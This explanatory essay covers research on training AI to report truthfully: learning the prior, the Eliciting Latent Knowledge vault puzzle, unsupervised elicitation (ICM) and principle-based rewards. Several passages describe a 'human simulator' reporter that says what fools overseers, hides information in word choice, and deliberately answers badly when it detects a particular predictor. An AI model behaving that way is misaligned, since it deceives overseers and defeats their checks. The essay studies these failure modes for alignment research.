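Prior(Z) is how probable a person thinks the text Z is before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would assign to y, the correct answer to question x, if they took Z as given. The sum covers all the past questions, but nobody has to read them all, because people judge a sample and a network learns to imitate their judgements. People then use the best Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

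With the signs reversed, this is minimum description length again, except that human judgement replaces the code. For the comparisons of answers with one, two and three paragraphs, one candidate for Z is that readers always want more detail, and another is that they tire after three paragraphs. Both fit the data. If people judge the second to be ten times as plausible, it is chosen, and if their judgement is correct, it gives the right advice about ten-paragraph answers. Enough data can still outweigh their judgement. If the first candidate gave each recorded choice a probability of 0.60 and the second gave 0.55, the first would score higher after 27 choices.

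Christiano considers a network's own prior unsafe because it depends on accidents of training, such as which weights have the smallest norm or are easiest for gradient descent to find. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why this matters most where people can't check the answers. A network trained to give answers that people accept might learn to be accurate or to say what will look right to them. Both produce the same answers wherever people can check, and saying what looks right may be simpler, since it never requires facts that people can't verify. Christiano's method is meant to avoid relying on the network to generalize to questions people can't check. The network only predicts how people would answer questions drawn from the same pool as those they have already answered, while people use their own beliefs to apply what was learned from the old questions to the new ones.

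Christiano himself listed serious problems with the idea. Searching for Z might be much harder than training a network directly, and the forecasts would be no better than those of a person who had read a few good pages. Better forecasts might require a Z as large as a library, and AI systems would then have to debate what it implies while people judged the debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea, later called it the right sort of direction but said she knew of no version that seemed likely to work.

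The size of Z is a particular difficulty. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that to match an ordinary network, Z would probably need to be about as big as the network's weights and look a lot like them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Geoffrey Irving also thought this was likely. Nobody can look at billions of numbers and judge how probable they are, the way people can judge a page of assumptions. Researchers would first need a way to translate those numbers into something people could understand.

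Daniel Kokotajlo also objected that imitation could hide rare disasters. Suppose a network learns from 10,000 human answers and then answers 100,000 questions from the same pool. If it gives a catastrophic answer on average once in 100,000 questions, it has a 90% chance of answering 10,000 questions without one, but a 63% chance of giving at least one in the full 100,000. Christiano agreed that sampling from the same pool guarantees only average quality, and treated rare failures as a separate problem. Christiano's proposal therefore offers a way to choose between hypotheses that people can read, but doesn't ensure that a network trained to imitate people will always follow that choice.

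### Reporting facts or reporting beliefs

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the worry about unverifiable answers into a precise puzzle about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible action. A thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would look fine. The predictor may still represent the theft internally, because that helps it forecast what happens next. Developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

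People supply the training answers, but only for cases they can understand. Two reporters fit all these answers. The direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. The hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example posed the same difficulty, because a person could judge only the log.

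A penalty on the reporter's complexity can favour simulation over translation, even though looking up a fact sounds simpler than modelling a human mind. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in a way so complicated and so unlike ours that translating it takes more description than modelling a person. Suppose the translator has to be 1% as long as the predictor, while the simulator takes 10 million bits however long the predictor is. With a predictor of 100 million bits, the translator takes 1 million bits and the penalty favours it. With a predictor of 10 billion bits, the translator takes 100 million bits and the penalty favours the simulator.

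If people have AI assistants by then, a model of what they would conclude must also grow. That could delay the point at which the simulator becomes simpler, or even prevent it, but developers have no guarantee of either.

A penalty on computing time could favor the translator because the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond. The translator could reuse that work, while the simulator would have to start again from the video. The counterexample is that translation may become slower as the predictor grows, until imitating a person takes less time. However, people can reason for longer when they have more time and help, so a simulator with a fixed amount of computing time would fall behind them. An improved counterexample is a model that uses all its computing time to make the best inferences it can, without copying human reasoning step by step. It would still make some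 mistakes, so developers might be able to find training questions that expose them.

Christiano and colleagues also considered other penalties, and in early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 (*ELK prize results*). The table lists two penalties from the original report, followed by four ideas from the competition.

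| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reliance on the predicted video | The translator can use earlier steps in the predictor's calculation | In some cases, less of the predictor's state is enough to tell what a person will believe than to tell what happened |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | The simulator can test which predictor it has and answer badly if it is the wrong one |
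| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Identical videos always get identical answers from the simulator | The simulator can use the state as a random number to pick a story that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | True answers carry useful information | The simulator can hide information in its choice of words |
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | The simulator suddenly changes its answer when the thief's screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store beliefs as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
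| Compress the predictor's state before reporting | A short summary may leave out what is needed to predict human mistakes | The shortest summary may be a description of what a person would believe |

Developers could block some of these tricks, but the simulator could use others. If developers standardise the wording, for instance, it can still hide information in its answers to questions that people cannot settle. A hundred such yes-or-no answers could carry up to 100 bits. Requiring the answers to be consistent with one another would reduce this capacity, but observation would still not settle the facts about tampering.

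The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. The counterexamples therefore don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. For the last idea in the table, it was unclear whether the bad summary could be computed in practice, and the Center expected the best compression to resemble direct translation in some places. Still, the puzzle shows that none of these penalties defines honesty. Each uses some other property that honest reporters probably have but dishonest ones might share.

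### Letting a pretrained model choose the labels

Experiments with current language models give a more encouraging picture. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to train models for tasks such as judging answers without any human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high score on

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

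The researchers measure mutual predictability by showing a pretrained model every labelled example except one and taking the log of the probability it gives to the missing label. They repeat this for each example and add up the results. A contradiction is a pair of labels that cannot both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

Their example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to mark these claims true or false, and the ban on contradictions leaves four. One marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, and another marks lying and cheating as more harmless. The other two pair honesty with cheating or lying with correct code, and the labels within each are hard to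 predict from one another. Consistency alone cannot separate the first two, just as simplicity could not separate R from −R. The pretrained model can separate them because it has learned what "harmless" means from text written by people.

The stated score wasn't enough by itself. Wen and colleagues found that searching for a high score still left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly. They usually started with α at 50. At that setting, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since it is counted once in each order, and increasing the probability of a single label from 0.94 to 0.98 raises the score by about as much. Without consistency rules, the search almost always gave every example the same label on comparisons of chatbot replies.

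The table shows the percentage of test cases that models judged correctly after training on different labels. For the comparison of replies, a judgment counts as correct if it agrees with the majority of four people.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (key) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (key) |
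| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (people) |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (key) |

People were right only 60% of the time on the blog task. A model that only reproduced their judgements would have done no better, so ICM can recover information that those people missed. The blog task is a mild version of the vault problem, though, because the researchers had an answer key and the internet contains many posts whose authors give their sex. Where no text reveals the truth, labels that record what people would believe could be just as predictable from one another as true labels.

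Wen and colleagues also compared ICM with CCS, an older method that looks for a consistent pattern in a model's internal activity. CCS scored 67% on the mathematics, 63% on the misconceptions and 53% on the replies. These figures overstate how well it performs, because CCS does not determine which side of the pattern means "true", and the researchers counted whichever gave the better result.

They then used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they do not show that people would rate the two assistants equally.

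Wen and colleagues designed one test to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and marked every poem that mentioned the sun as better than one that did not. ICM was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing. The pretrained model used a different standard for good poems, and the unlabelled poems contained no information about this person's taste.

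*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects these results to description length. It treats the pretrained model as a code that gives coherent sets of labels short descriptions, and proves that this kind of self-improvement works when the model's prior is close to the process that generates the data. On this account, ICM has a stated criterion, but pretraining supplies the notation in which description length is measured. ICM works for concepts that have short descriptions because people have written about them often, and fails for a private taste in poems. People still supply the criterion through the pretraining text, which they wrote for other reasons.

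### Written principles and scoring guides

Telling the model "Prefer poems that mention the sun" would have solved the poem task. If there were a million equally likely tastes in poetry, that sentence would supply about 20 bits, enough to pick out one of them. A comparison supplies at most one bit, and often much less.

Developers use such instructions in several ways. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles, and a language model picks which of two replies follows them better. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. Other systems use rubrics, which list what a good reply to a particular prompt should contain. A language model awards points for each item, and the total is the reward.

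A principle can settle a choice that comparisons leave open. In the example where accuracy and length always rose together, weights of (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) all fitted the comparisons. The principle "Choose the more accurate reply, whatever its length" selects (3, 0) without any new comparisons. "Choose the more helpful reply" leaves the choice open, because a reader might find a longer reply either more or less helpful. A model applying that principle has to judge which reply is more helpful using what it learned in pretraining, and Christian and colleagues' experiments suggest that models from different developers would judge this differently.

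More detailed instructions leave less room for interpretation, but they can leave things out. The scoring guides that made replies longer in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were presumably not meant to give length so much weight, but they specified what a good reply contains more often than what it should omit. The explicit criterion at least made this imbalance visible, since anyone could add up the weights, whereas an ordinary reward model's preference for length shows up only in tests.

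Wen and colleagues suggest combining principles with ICM, which would label which reply follows each principle more closely, but they say people would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. People can check this by looking at cases where two readings disagree, such as a short accurate reply against a long inaccurate one, and can then rewrite the principle. This fails when they cannot tell which reading a decision followed. A model that applies "Prefer the honest reply" and one that applies "Prefer the reply that a person checking it would consider honest" will agree on every case people can check. Writing "really honest" in the principle would not separate them, because the model would have to interpret those words too.
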